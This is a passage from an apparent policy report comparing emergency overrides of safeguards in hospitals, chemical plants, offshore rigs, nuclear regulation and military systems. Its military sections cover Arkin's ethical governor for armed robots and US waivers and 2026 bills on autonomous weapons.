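| Other staff's share of completed accesses | 84% | 84% |

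The warning stopped 45% of attempts by unauthorised staff, but some of those attempts may have been repeats. Farinha and colleagues suspected that new users took the warning for a software fault and tried again. The last row of the table shows that staff outside the authorised group accounted for 84% of all accesses before the change and 84% of successful accesses afterwards, so most readers of genetic reports used the emergency procedure as the ordinary way to open them.

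Staff also seem to have changed how they responded to the warning. In the first 15 weeks, 156 of the 177 abandoned attempts ended with the user choosing "no". Over the whole period to 2012, only 171 ended with the user clicking the button to decline, while 2,366 ended with the user closing the browser. If both studies counted the same button, staff almost stopped using it after the first 15 weeks. Ferreira and colleagues wondered whether some users believed that closing the window would leave no trace.

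This evidence doesn't show that the doctors were snooping, because a log that counts overrides measures how often staff used them, not whether they misused them. Many of the Porto overrides probably had good medical reasons, which would make them the hospital equivalent of lifting a false block.

### Finding misuse in a large log

Magnussen and Stavik, two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, simulated a manual review of every entry in the override log and found that it would take more time than a large hospital has. Researchers have therefore tried using software to clear the legitimate overrides first.

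*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes a program that searches a hospital's database for a link between a patient and an employee that would explain why the employee opened the patient's record. For example, Alice's appointment with Dr Dave explains why he opened hers. At the University of Michigan Health System, whose record system produced more than 4 million log entries in one week, such links explained over 94% of accesses. That figure covers all accesses, most of them routine, and overrides would presumably be harder to explain. With 4 million entries a week, the unexplained 6% would still leave up to 240,000 to review.

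Two studies from 2018 examined break-glass access. In *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a large university medical center into plausible and questionable ones, so that the hospital's data protection officer could examine the questionable ones instead of random samples. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) profiled how each user at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam broke the glass and compared each profile with those of the user's peers. Experts at the hospital found the results useful for investigating suspicious behaviour.

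Peer comparison is less useful where overriding is common, because it picks out people who differ from their colleagues. If a whole department breaks the glass every day, nobody in it stands out.

Most of the newer work is also about detection and design, and recent counts of overrides at named hospitals are hard to find. Yeng and colleagues reviewed AI methods for spotting irregular access by health staff and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. They then tested several methods on simulated logs. The most precise method in their main comparison had a precision of 0.655, meaning about a third of its alarms were false. A different setup reached 0.998, but simulated staff are easier to classify than real ones.

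*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a narrower override. Software would infer the kind of emergency from the evidence and issue a signed digital token that opens only the relevant parts of the record for a limited time. This would limit the damage from a bad override even if nobody reviewed it, but the doctor would depend on software that could misidentify the emergency.

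### Medication cabinets and the death at Vanderbilt

Hospital wards keep many drugs in automated dispensing cabinets. Normally a pharmacist checks the doctor's order before the nurse selects the drug from the patient's list. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the pharmacist's check, which can save a life when a patient stops breathing.

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Vaught typed "VE" into the drug cabinet but got no match, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name. She used the override, which gave her a much wider choice of drugs, typed "VE" again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed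 warnings on the screen and the vial and gave the drug to Murphey, who died the next day.

A pharmacist had already approved the midazolam, so Vaught could have taken it without an override. The cabinet in effect blocked a legitimate request because it did not recognise the brand name. But the override also gave access to other drugs, including one that no doctor had ordered for this patient.

Vaught told the Tennessee Board of Nursing in 2021 that nurses at Vanderbilt had overridden the medication cabinets every day and could not get a bag of fluids without doing so. The hospital was replacing its records system at the time, and she said Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. A Vanderbilt medication safety officer testified at Vaught's trial that the hospital had fixed its technical problems with the cabinets weeks before Murphey's death. Both accounts may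 be true, because nurses could have kept overriding the cabinets out of habit after the problems were fixed.

Review did not work well either. Vanderbilt did not report the medication error to state or federal regulators, and the case became public only after an anonymous tip led to a federal inspection in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

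The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, later tightened its advice. It told hospitals to keep the list of drugs available by override short, require a doctor's order even for an override, and monitor whether each use was appropriate. It also recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name in a search. A nurse who had to type "VERSE" would not have seen vecuronium on the screen. The five-letter requirement leaves the override just as fast for the right drug and does not depend on hurried judgement or later review.

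### Why overrides become routine

Much of the overuse starts with default permissions that do not match the work staff do. At a hospital in Porto that treated more than 5,300 patients a day, 11 doctors had direct access. In 834 of the 3,071 overrides there, the user chose the preset reason "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", and in 57 more the user typed something similar. In another 525, the user wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. In all of these cases, which make up 46% of the overrides, the user claimed an ordinary right to the report rather than an emergency.

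Such mismatches are hard to avoid. Fabbri and LeFevre point out that trainee doctors may change departments as often as once a week, so permissions can be out of date almost as soon as someone sets them. A no-strike list also goes out of date when clinics move.

Stock reasons make the problem worse by hiding it. In Porto, the most common choice, at 40%, was that the user urgently needed the report, which gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. Typed reasons are not much better when people reuse the same sentence. One of the three heaviest users wrote "I asked the patient's exam" in 124 of 126 overrides.

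Another of the three chose the "authorised group" reason every time, 67 times in 2009–2010 and 64 times in 2011–2012. The hospital should have granted this person the permission if the reason was correct, and stopped the overrides if it was not. Apparently it did neither in almost four years, although the system had been designed to email superiors every week. Ferreira and colleagues observe that organisations rarely use such logs for monitoring unless a serious breach needs investigating. Staff who break the glass repeatedly without hearing from anyone will reasonably conclude that nobody objects.

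Researchers usually recommend fixing the permissions. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in the Norwegian log to work out which needs the ordinary rules should cover. Magnussen and Stavik also thought that better-fitted rules would probably help, and Ferreira and colleagues called for a review of Porto's list. The case for this is strong, but it rests mainly on the reasons staff gave, and there is little evidence comparing hospitals before and after they rewrote their rules.

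Hospitals can also put the barrier in front of fewer records. Some require staff to break the glass to open the record of any colleague or colleague's relative. The American Medical Association advises applying this only to the records of employees who request it, because HIPAA's privacy rule does not require it for all employees and the extra steps take time away from patients (Henry, 2025, *Myth or fact?*). Fewer prompts should mean fewer routine overrides, and each remaining one would be easier to notice.

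However, a hospital can lower its override rate by giving everyone wide access from the start, so a falling rate is not always an improvement. The Norwegian auditors found that staff already had ordinary access to more records than their work required, which meant they could misuse those records without an override. Similarly, a fall in military overrides would not be an improvement if a force achieved it by raising its limit on civilian deaths.

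### Who gains and who bears the risk

When a doctor breaks the glass in a real emergency, the patient gains the most and also bears most of the risk. The patient might get the right treatment sooner, but a stranger might also read about an old illness. Most people would accept that if they were conscious and could be asked. If the doctor is only curious, the patient bears all of the harm and gains nothing. Stark and colleagues warn that the harm can be irreversible, for instance when private details reach an employer.

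Medication cabinet overrides also benefit the hospital, because they keep a ward running while its software is faulty. At Vanderbilt, the patient faced the greatest risk, and the nurse who used the override faced a criminal trial.

When a commander overrides the block on striking a clinic, by contrast, the gain goes mainly to the troops under fire, while the patients and staff bear most of the risk and the strike does nothing for their care. A patient in Norway can look up who opened their record and complain. Some people in a clinic under attack might not survive to complain, and those who did would have no access to the attacker's log.

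## How industrial and nuclear plants bypass safety limits

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have automatic safety systems that stop equipment when it becomes dangerous. Operators sometimes have to disable these systems temporarily, which engineers call a bypass. Warships have a similar override, the battleshort, which keeps equipment running in combat when its safety devices would otherwise shut it down. A hospital's break-glass procedure usually opens one record, but a bypass can leave a whole process unprotected for hours or days, so it is closer to suspending a legal limit for a period. Industry also calls for another form of protection while the first is off, which hospitals mostly do not.

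### What a safety instrumented system does

A safety instrumented system works separately from the controls that run a plant from minute to minute. Sensors measure a quantity such as pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a fixed limit, and valves or switches act if the reading crosses it. For example, the system might close a vessel's feed valve when the pressure gets too high. Wolters Kluwer (2017) describes each safety function as a specific action against a specific hazard, with a defined degree of risk reduction. A function at safety integrity level 1 cuts the risk by a factor of about 10, level 2 by about 100 and level 3 by about 1,000.

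Plants bypass safety functions for ordinary reasons, such as testing and start-up. Without a bypass, a technician who tests a pressure sensor by feeding it a high reading would shut the plant down. At start-up, a function that stops a pump when the flow is low would stop the pump before flow could begin.

### How a plant controls a bypass

The international standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. Clause 11.8.5 requires compensating measures whenever a bypass begins, according to the trade site Instrumentation Tools. These may be redundant equipment, such as a second sensor, or a procedure, such as posting an operator at a gauge beside a manual valve. Clause 16.2.4 allows the plant to keep running during the bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Schneider Electric, which makes such systems,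 reproduces this clause in a product document.

The standard also requires plants to tell operators what to do before and during a bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. Under the good practice that Instrumentation Tools describes, plants also review and approve a bypass before it starts, usually through a written permit. The control room then displays and tracks every active bypass, and auditors check whether staff used them properly. Someone must also make sure that staff remove the bypass once it is no longer needed.

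A military system could fairly easily display active overrides and end them automatically, but substitute protection is harder to find. If a commander switched off the medical codes for a district, an officer would have to check each target another way, such as with fresh imagery, before releasing a strike. That check would take up some of the time the suspension was supposed to save. A plant working to the standard would have to stop the process if nobody were free to make a comparable check.

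### How risk grows with the hours

Suppose pressure in a vessel reaches a dangerous level once every ten years on average, and a level 2 function fails to act on one in 100 of those occasions. The vessel would then burst about once every 1,000 years.

If the function is off for a fraction *f* of the year, the expected number of bursts per year is

0.1 × [*f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × 0.01]

where *q* is the chance that nothing else stops the burst during the bypass. With no substitute, *q* is 1. If an operator watching the gauge would catch nine cases in ten, *q* is 0.1.

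| Hours off per year | Average time between bursts, no substitute | Average time between bursts, operator watching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 8 | 917 years | 992 years |
| 168 (one week) | 345 years | 853 years |
| 720 (30 days) | 109 years | 575 years |
| 8,760 (all year) | 10 years | 100 years |

One eight-hour shift without protection adds about 9% to the yearly risk, and about 88 hours doubles it. The risk doubles sooner when the bypassed protection is better, because the starting risk is lower. Under the same assumptions, bypassing a level 3 function would double the risk in under nine hours.

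The calculation assumes that dangerous pressure is equally likely at any hour, but plants often bypass protection during start-up, when conditions are least stable. If dangerous pressure were ten times as likely during start-up, eight hours of bypass would add as much risk as 80 hours of bypass during normal operation.

When a limit in a targeting system is suspended for a period of time, the number of attacks in that period matters more than its length. At the opening pace of the Iran war, six hours would include about 250 strikes. If the limit would have correctly blocked one strike in 100, suspending it for those six hours would let through two or three unlawful attacks.

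The risk of a single-action override has to be calculated differently from that of a plant bypass, because a plant can bypass a function when nothing is wrong, whereas a commander overrides a limit that has already blocked an action. The risk of the override depends on how many of the overridden blocks were correct, and a short time limit does not reduce it.

### The interlocks at Bayer CropScience

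On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded during a long start-up at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate plants, found that a bypass was part of the cause.

The vessel used heat to break down leftover methomyl, a toxic pesticide. If methomyl enters a vessel that is too cold, it accumulates instead of breaking down, and can later react all at once. Safety interlocks kept methomyl out until the vessel was hot enough. But the heater was inadequate, and operators had to bypass the interlocks to start the unit. John Bresland, the board's chairman, told a House of Representatives hearing that the practice was "longstanding and was known to Bayer managers and engineers".

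The operators had also failed to fill the vessel with heated solvent first, which the start-up procedure required. They had been working shifts of 12 hours or more, up to seven days a week. The interlocks meant to guard against the effects of such mistakes were off.

Bayer could have removed the need for the bypass by installing a better heater. Each bypass got the unit running but left the fault for the next start-up, just as overriding a wrong no-strike entry leaves the entry uncorrected. After enough successful starts, staff probably came to think the interlocks were faulty.

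The company resumed production sooner by putting its workers and neighbours at risk. About 40,000 people living nearby had to shelter in place, according to *Bayer Accused Of Skirting Safety*, a press summary at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. EHS Today (2011) relays the board's finding that pieces of the vessel could have hit piping on a tank of methyl isocyanate if they had taken a different path. Methyl isocyanate is the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

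In its final report, the CSB (2011) recommended that West Virginia create a regulation for overseeing chemical plants. The bypass had continued even though managers and engineers inside the company had known about it all along.

### The alarms on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 crew members and starting a huge oil spill. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July that the general alarm had been "inhibited" so gas would not set it off automatically. He said rig managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, a Los Angeles Times story that Truthdig republished, adds that he had discovered the setting about a year earlier and asked about it.

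The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) investigated the Deepwater Horizon accident jointly with the federal bureau that regulated offshore drilling. Its account, as quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, describes a narrower practice than the headlines did. It was standard practice to inhibit "certain gas detectors", which still reported gas to a control panel but did not sound an alarm. gCaptain, a shipping news site, defends this on the grounds that smoke in a welding shop or steam from a shower can trigger a detector, and that the crew on the bridge could still see the warning.

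According to gCaptain, the rig relied on a person watching a panel in place of an automatic alarm. That person had to notice the warning, believe it and sound the general alarm by hand, possibly during a severe emergency. The Coast Guard found that the crew did not follow its own emergency procedures on notification. The alarms did not cause the blowout, and this evidence does not establish that an automatic alarm would have saved any of the 11 people who died.

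The crew bore the risk, as Bayer's neighbours did, but they also benefited because the arrangement let them sleep. However, managers had made the choice, and a sleeping crew member could not know that a particular detector was silent.

When a detector often gives false alarms, fixing or moving it is better than silencing it indefinitely. Commanders are similarly tempted to dismiss alerts about old targeting data when most of those alerts turn out not to matter.

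### The nuclear rule: 10 CFR 50.54(x)

US nuclear regulation has a closer civil model of a legal override. A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the operators may run it, such as how many cooling pumps must be ready for use. Under section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, a plant may depart from its licence or these specifications when:

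- there is an emergency;
- the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety; and
- no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

The last condition is looser than the 1999 Hague Protocol's rule for ordinary cultural property, which requires that no feasible alternative exist. A reactor operator has to rule out only the lawful alternatives that come to mind in time.

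The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, proposed the rule because licensees had been reluctant to take emergency actions, presumably for fear of breaching their licences (NRC, 1982). The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the proposal (*Staff Requirements*, 1982). The licensees' reluctance is the best argument for having an override. Without one, a person may obey a limit in a situation its drafters never considered, and people may die as a result.

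Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone acts. At a reactor that has shut down permanently, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The plant does not need the NRC's permission first. Senior operators work on shift, so they can approve a departure quickly, but they hold personal NRC licences and risk their careers if they decide badly.

Section 50.72, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, gives a plant one hour to tell the NRC that it has bypassed a safety limit, unless it has already reported the event as a declared emergency, which has its own one-hour deadline. No other non-emergency event has such a short deadline. The plant has four hours to report a shutdown required by its technical specifications, and can have eight hours to report serious damage to a main safety barrier. The NRC can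 also require the plant to keep a line open to the NRC's operations centre during the event.

Section 50.73, *Licensee event report system*, requires a written report to follow within 60 days. The report must describe what happened, assess the consequences for safety, set out corrective action and name someone who can answer questions. It must also refer to any similar events at the same plant that the licensee knows of. A hospital in Porto overlooked a user who gave the same stock reason 131 times, which it could hardly have done if it had been required to report similar events in this way.

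### Suspending security, and the national security exception

A parallel rule, 10 CFR 73.55(p), covers security measures such as patrols and access checks. A plant may suspend them in an emergency on the same terms, for instance to let firefighters in without the usual checks. It may also suspend them in severe weather to protect its guards. According to an NRC (2014) notice on one plant's request for an exemption, a licensed senior operator's approval is enough in an emergency. In severe weather, that operator must also have input from the security supervisor or manager. The plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit.

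The weather provision makes the guards safer but leaves the public slightly more exposed to sabotage. Section 50.54(x) does not shift risk this way, because an operator may set a safety limit aside only to protect the public, the same people the limit was meant to protect. Overriding a block on attacking a clinic in order to save troops is closer to the weather provision.

Section 50.54(dd) provides a separate exception for military needs. It allows a plant to depart from its licence in a national security emergency, which only an act of Congress or a presidential order or directive can establish. The action must be immediately needed for objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC, and there must be no immediately apparent way to meet them within the licence. When the purpose is national security rather than public safety, the decision therefore moves from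 the senior operator on shift to the top of government. The one-hour reporting rule refers only to departures under 50.54(x), though the NRC would already know the objectives because it passed them on.

The NRC has kept this design in Part 53, its newer set of rules for reactors. *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the provision for emergency departures, *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* repeats the one for national security, and Part 53 also keeps the requirement to report within one hour. The NRC plans to drop certain non-emergency notifications from section 50.72, and *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes revising the agency's security rules, including those on reporting events. As of July 2026, licensees still had to report emergency departures within one hour.

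### How often operators have used it

There appears to be no published count of departures under 50.54(x), and no general NRC assessment of whether operators used the rule well. Since every departure should have produced a report, someone could compile a count from the NRC's files. Until then, the belief that departures have stayed rare rests on indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence is reasonable. The trigger is an immediate danger to the public, which few reactors ever face, and the rule was a response to too little emergency action. However, the NRC proposed new guidance on the approval requirement in *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), some 25 years after the rule was introduced. Plants may have been interpreting the requirement differently, and operators who seldom used the rule would have had little chance to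 notice.

### Why one exception may stay rare while another becomes routine

Workers bypassed safeguards because of recurring inconveniences, a weak heater at Bayer and false alarms on Deepwater Horizon. Section 50.54(x) does not cover inconvenience. A plant that wants relief for a lesser reason than an emergency, such as avoiding a needless shutdown that a strict reading of its specifications would require, has to ask the NRC to amend its licence or to decide not to enforce the requirement. NRC guidance expects staff to grant such enforcement discretion infrequently, and not to plants that created the urgency by applying late for an amendment. This separate process keeps ordinary cases out of the emergency rule. The doctors in Porto who said they had a normal right to see genetic reports had no working equivalent, so they kept using the break-the-glass override.

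The other large difference is who finds out about the bypass. Bayer's managers and engineers knew about the bypassed interlocks, and Williams's superiors knew about the alarms, but they also wanted production to restart or the crew to sleep. A reactor operator who departs from the licence has to explain it within the hour to an agency that gains nothing from the plant's output and can penalise the plant's owner. An override log that goes only to the commander's superior would be closer to the arrangement at Bayer.

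It is hard to know how much these safeguards explain the rule's rare use. Reactor emergencies are rare, so plants might seldom invoke the rule even if reporting were weak, whereas Bayer's heater gave operators a reason to use the bypass at start-up after start-up. If Bayer had had to report each bypass within an hour, the reports might have forced a repair, or they might have gone unread, as the weekly emails in Porto did.

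Armed forces at war would have both problems, since emergencies are common and an outdated database can produce false blocks every day. If a system blocked 5% of 1,000 strikes in a day and commanders overrode half of those blocks, the force would have to report and examine 25 overrides before the next day's began. To get the nuclear rule's results, the force would first have to reduce that number by correcting its records and handling routine exceptions through another channel.

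## Overrides and waivers that armed forces already have

Armed forces already have ways to set a safeguard aside in an emergency. During combat, a warship's crew can stop a safety device from shutting down equipment. A senior Pentagon official can also waive the usual reviews of an autonomous weapon. Neither suspends international humanitarian law (IHL). The closest thing to an override of encoded law is in the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for armed robots, which he and his colleagues tested in simulation.

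### Battleshort

Military electronics have automatic cutoffs, much like household wiring. If a circuit draws too much current, a breaker cuts the power, and if a transmitter gets too hot, it shuts down. This saves the equipment, but a ship that loses its radar while a missile is approaching may not survive. A capability called battleshort keeps the radar running. AOP-38, NATO's glossary of munitions safety terms, defines it as the capability to bypass certain safety features so that a system can complete its mission without interruption from them. These features typically guard against electrical overload and overheating.

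NASA borrowed the idea for the first Moon landing in 1969. Staff in Houston blocked the Mission Control building's main circuit breakers from opening. Gene Kranz, the flight director, preferred to risk a fire rather than a power cut during the descent.

Battleshort is a period suspension, because the equipment stays unprotected until someone restores the safety features. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers must treat the resulting danger like any other hazard by identifying what could go wrong, estimating its severity and likelihood, and reducing the risk where they can. An official must then formally accept the remaining risk, and the higher the risk, the more senior the official must be. For the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the equipment's users must agree first.

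Civilians near a target have no such representative. A crew that switches on battleshort bears most of the danger but also gains the most if the radar keeps working.

The larger difference is that a crew may use battleshort even when the safety device has correctly detected a danger. If the radar is about to burn out, the captain may sensibly prefer losing it to losing the ship. A commander cannot reason this way when a system correctly blocks an attack. If the clinic is full of patients and nobody is firing from it, the attack is unlawful however much the troops would gain. Battleshort is therefore a good model for the switch and its formal acceptance of risk, but not for the decision to use it.

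### How Arkin's governor checks a strike

Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" with money from the US Army Research Office. Arkin took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that selects a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it checks every proposed use of lethal force before any weapon fires.

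The governor stores each rule as a record. The record includes the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, such as the laws of war, and a flag that marks it as active or inactive. It also includes a short and a full description for people to read, and a logical expression for the software to evaluate. In one example, the rule protects cultural property, and its expression is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The laws of war go into a long-term store that applies to every mission, while the rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term store.

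The check starts with evidence. Software turns the robot's sensor data and mission information into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or near a medical facility. The governor then applies the active rules in order:

1. **Prohibitions.** If any prohibition applies to the proposed strike, the governor blocks it.
2. **Obligations.** If no prohibition applies, at least one rule of engagement must require the robot to fire. Otherwise the governor blocks the strike.
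3. **Proportionality.** The governor searches for the combination of weapon and firing position that would neutralise the target with the least harm to others. It starts with the most effective weapon and discards any position that would break a prohibition. If the expected harm is too high for the military importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, the robot does not fire.

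When the governor blocks a strike, it replaces the lethal action with a harmless one. In the prototype, the robot carried on with its mission. The governor also reports which rules the strike would have broken, so the robot's planning software or a human commander can find another way. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is supposed to notify friendly forces so they can take a prisoner.

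The second check makes the governor stricter than IHL, which permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. The governor would therefore block some lawful attacks, and a force could relax this check without overriding the law. The field for a rule's origin, which the US no-strike list lacks, would show an operator whether a block came from the laws of war or from the mission's orders.

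However, the governor depends on accurate evidence. Arkin assumed that robots would eventually be able to distinguish fighters from civilians accurately enough to meet a threshold of certainty that someone sets before each mission, and he acknowledged that this was a major assumption. The proportionality step also requires someone to assign a value to the target's military importance so that the software can compare it with the expected harm, but IHL provides no such value. Simulations can show that the software follows its rules, but not that its values are right.

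### Overriding the governor

Arkin's wider design lets an operator override the governor, either by stopping a strike it would permit or by releasing one it has blocked. This report covers only the second kind of override.

An operator can override a rule by setting its flag to inactive, and the governor then ignores the rule. This is simple to build, but it may affect more than the operator wants, because the rule drops out of the checks for the whole mission. Switching off the protection of cultural property to attack one museum, for example, would leave every other museum in the area unprotected too. To override a rule for a single action, the software would have to attach the exception to one target and switch the rule back on after the strike.

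The design treats changes to the laws of war more strictly than changes to a mission's orders. Altering the long-term store requires two-key permission, which presumably means that two people have to authorise the change together, as they do for the launch of some nuclear missiles. This would stop one angry or exhausted officer from removing a protection, but it would be less effective against a shared mistake. If both officers rely on the same report that fighters have taken over a clinic, the second approval adds little unless the second officer has other evidence.

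A two-key override, which two officers must authorise, cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. It makes sense for correcting a rule that programmers encoded badly or adding a treaty exception they left out, but the officers cannot authorise an exception to the ban on attacking civilians.

In Arkin's design, the governor's procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, uses the written description of each rule to explain the legal issue to the operator. An operator who released a blocked strike on a superior's orders could therefore hardly claim later that they did not know which rule had blocked it.

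### Waiving review of an autonomous weapon

US policy on autonomous weapons works at an earlier stage, before any weapon has a target. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers their design, review and use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defense law, describe two rounds of senior approval for such a weapon:

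- **Before formal development:** the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- **Before use in operations:** the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and again the Vice Chairman.

Any of these officials can ask for a waiver if there is an "urgent military need", and the Deputy Secretary of Defense decides whether to grant it. Suppose an enemy begins using a new kind of drone swarm and a US company has an autonomous interceptor almost ready. The normal approvals might take longer than the troops can wait, so the Deputy Secretary could let the interceptor go into service without those approvals.

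The waiver removes a check on the weapon but doesn't change the rules about what it may attack. The original 2012 directive made this clearer by excluding legal review from the waiver, so lawyers still had to examine a weapon that skipped the rest of the process. A waiver also would not help the commander in the clinic case, because any limit in the interceptor's software on firing near hospitals would remain.

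Senior review can reveal that a weapon misidentifies ambulances. A waiver that skips the review doesn't change the law, but it can make a breach more likely. The waiver also covers every use of the weapon until somebody ends it, so its effect is closer to suspending a limit for a period than to lifting it for a single attack.

### What Congress learns about a waiver

In the defense act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 also required annual reports, through the end of 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys, including any that received a waiver.

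Section 1061 of the act for 2026 added a requirement that the Pentagon notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex. The act does not give Congress a veto, so a committee that objects would have to respond through hearings, funding or new legislation.

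Thirty days is a long time in a fast campaign. By one count, 13,000 targets were attacked in about the first month of the Iran war. A waiver at the start of a similar campaign could cover weeks of strikes before the committees heard of it. By comparison, a US nuclear plant must report an emergency departure from its licence within one hour, though its operator has far less reason than a military to hide the details from an enemy.

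In their commentary, Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1061 does not require the Pentagon to send an update if a waiver outlasts the period in the original notice. For example, officials might tell the committees in January that a waiver should last six months, extend it in July, and never send another notice. Nor does the section require updates on waivers with no end date. The annual reports might not cover these waivers, because they would not necessarily include those from earlier years. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end, and regular updates on open-ended ones.

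This criticism is fair, though the gap is only partial. The notice includes the expected duration, so a committee member's staff could note the date and ask what happened. But that check depends on somebody in Congress remembering, and the Pentagon has no reason to remind them. A deadline that ends the waiver unless somebody acts would be a stronger check than a notice that somebody has to follow up.

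### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, several members of Congress proposed turning parts of the directive into law, with exceptions of their own. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, in March. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary of Defense could waive only the third prohibition.

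In June, Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, submitted a shorter text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), for the House's version of the 2027 defense act. It covers only "offensive" lethal force. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so submitting one does not guarantee a vote.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a broader bill the same month, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. According to her office's summary, a list of "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, would need written approval from an under secretary or the Vice Chairman. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before deployment. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for purposes such as missile interception. For a weapon outside those exceptions, the Secretary would have to ask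 Congress for a joint resolution of approval.

The table compares these proposals with the waiver now in force.

| Measure | Trigger | Authority | Duration | Renewal | Notice to Congress | What it suspends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 with section 1061 (in force) | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | No cap in section 1061; notice gives the expected length | No terms in section 1061 | Within 30 days after the waiver | Senior review of the weapon |
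| Slotkin's bill | Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, plus an error-rate test | Secretary of Defense, who may not delegate | Up to one year | Up to one year | Within 5 days after the waiver | The requirement of appropriate human judgment and supervision |
| Barrett's amendment | Imminent threat to national security | Secretary of Defense | No cap; report gives the length | No terms | Within 5 days after the waiver | The requirement of appropriate human judgment in offensive lethal force |
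| Gillibrand's bill: late notice | Extraordinary circumstances | Secretary of Defense | Applies once, to the first deployment | None | Up to 48 hours after deployment | Only the 15 days' advance notice |
| Gillibrand's bill: special approval | A weapon outside the bill's exceptions | Congress, by joint resolution | Three years | No terms in the summary | Congress votes before fielding | The bill's ban, for that weapon |

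Gillibrand's emergency exception is the narrowest in the table. The weapon still needs its approval, testing and legal review, and the emergency changes only when Congress is notified. Barrett's is the loosest, because the Secretary only has to determine that an imminent threat requires a waiver and could then set any duration. The report to Congress would have to describe the mission in which the Pentagon expects to use the weapon, which section 1061 does not require.

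Slotkin's one-year limit partly addresses the criticism of section 1061, because a waiver would lapse unless the Secretary certified again that it was necessary. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a waiver could still last for a whole war. The bill also requires a new notice when the Pentagon changes a system's algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets substantially from those in the earlier waiver. This matters because a software update can turn an approved weapon into a different one without visibly changing the hardware.

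### Slotkin's error-rate test

Before issuing a waiver, the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon is no more likely to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing the same job under equivalent conditions. No other waiver in the table requires evidence about how well the weapon performs.

The test requires many trials. If human operators make an error in 2% of engagements, the Pentagon would need 149 realistic trials without a single error to be 95% confident that the weapon's error rate was below 2%. If the human rate is one in 1,000, it would need 2,995 trials. A force in an emergency may not have the time or the test ranges to run them. The bill does not specify a level of confidence, so an official in a hurry could rely on far fewer trials. Some weapons would have no human error rate for comparison, because no person controls hundreds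 of drones at once.

Even a weapon that passes may cause more harm than the operators it replaces, because it attacks more often. A human team that attacks 50 targets a day with a 2% error rate makes one error a day on average. A weapon with the same error rate that attacks 1,000 targets a day makes 20.

The wording of the test is also a problem, because a commander can intend something unlawful. A weapon that accurately destroys a clinic because the commander wanted it destroyed has produced the intended result. The bill partly makes up for this elsewhere by requiring the notice to Congress to include test results on how often the system misidentifies targets or takes unintended action. But those results would not cover a target that the commander chose unlawfully.

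### Why the waivers leave IHL in force

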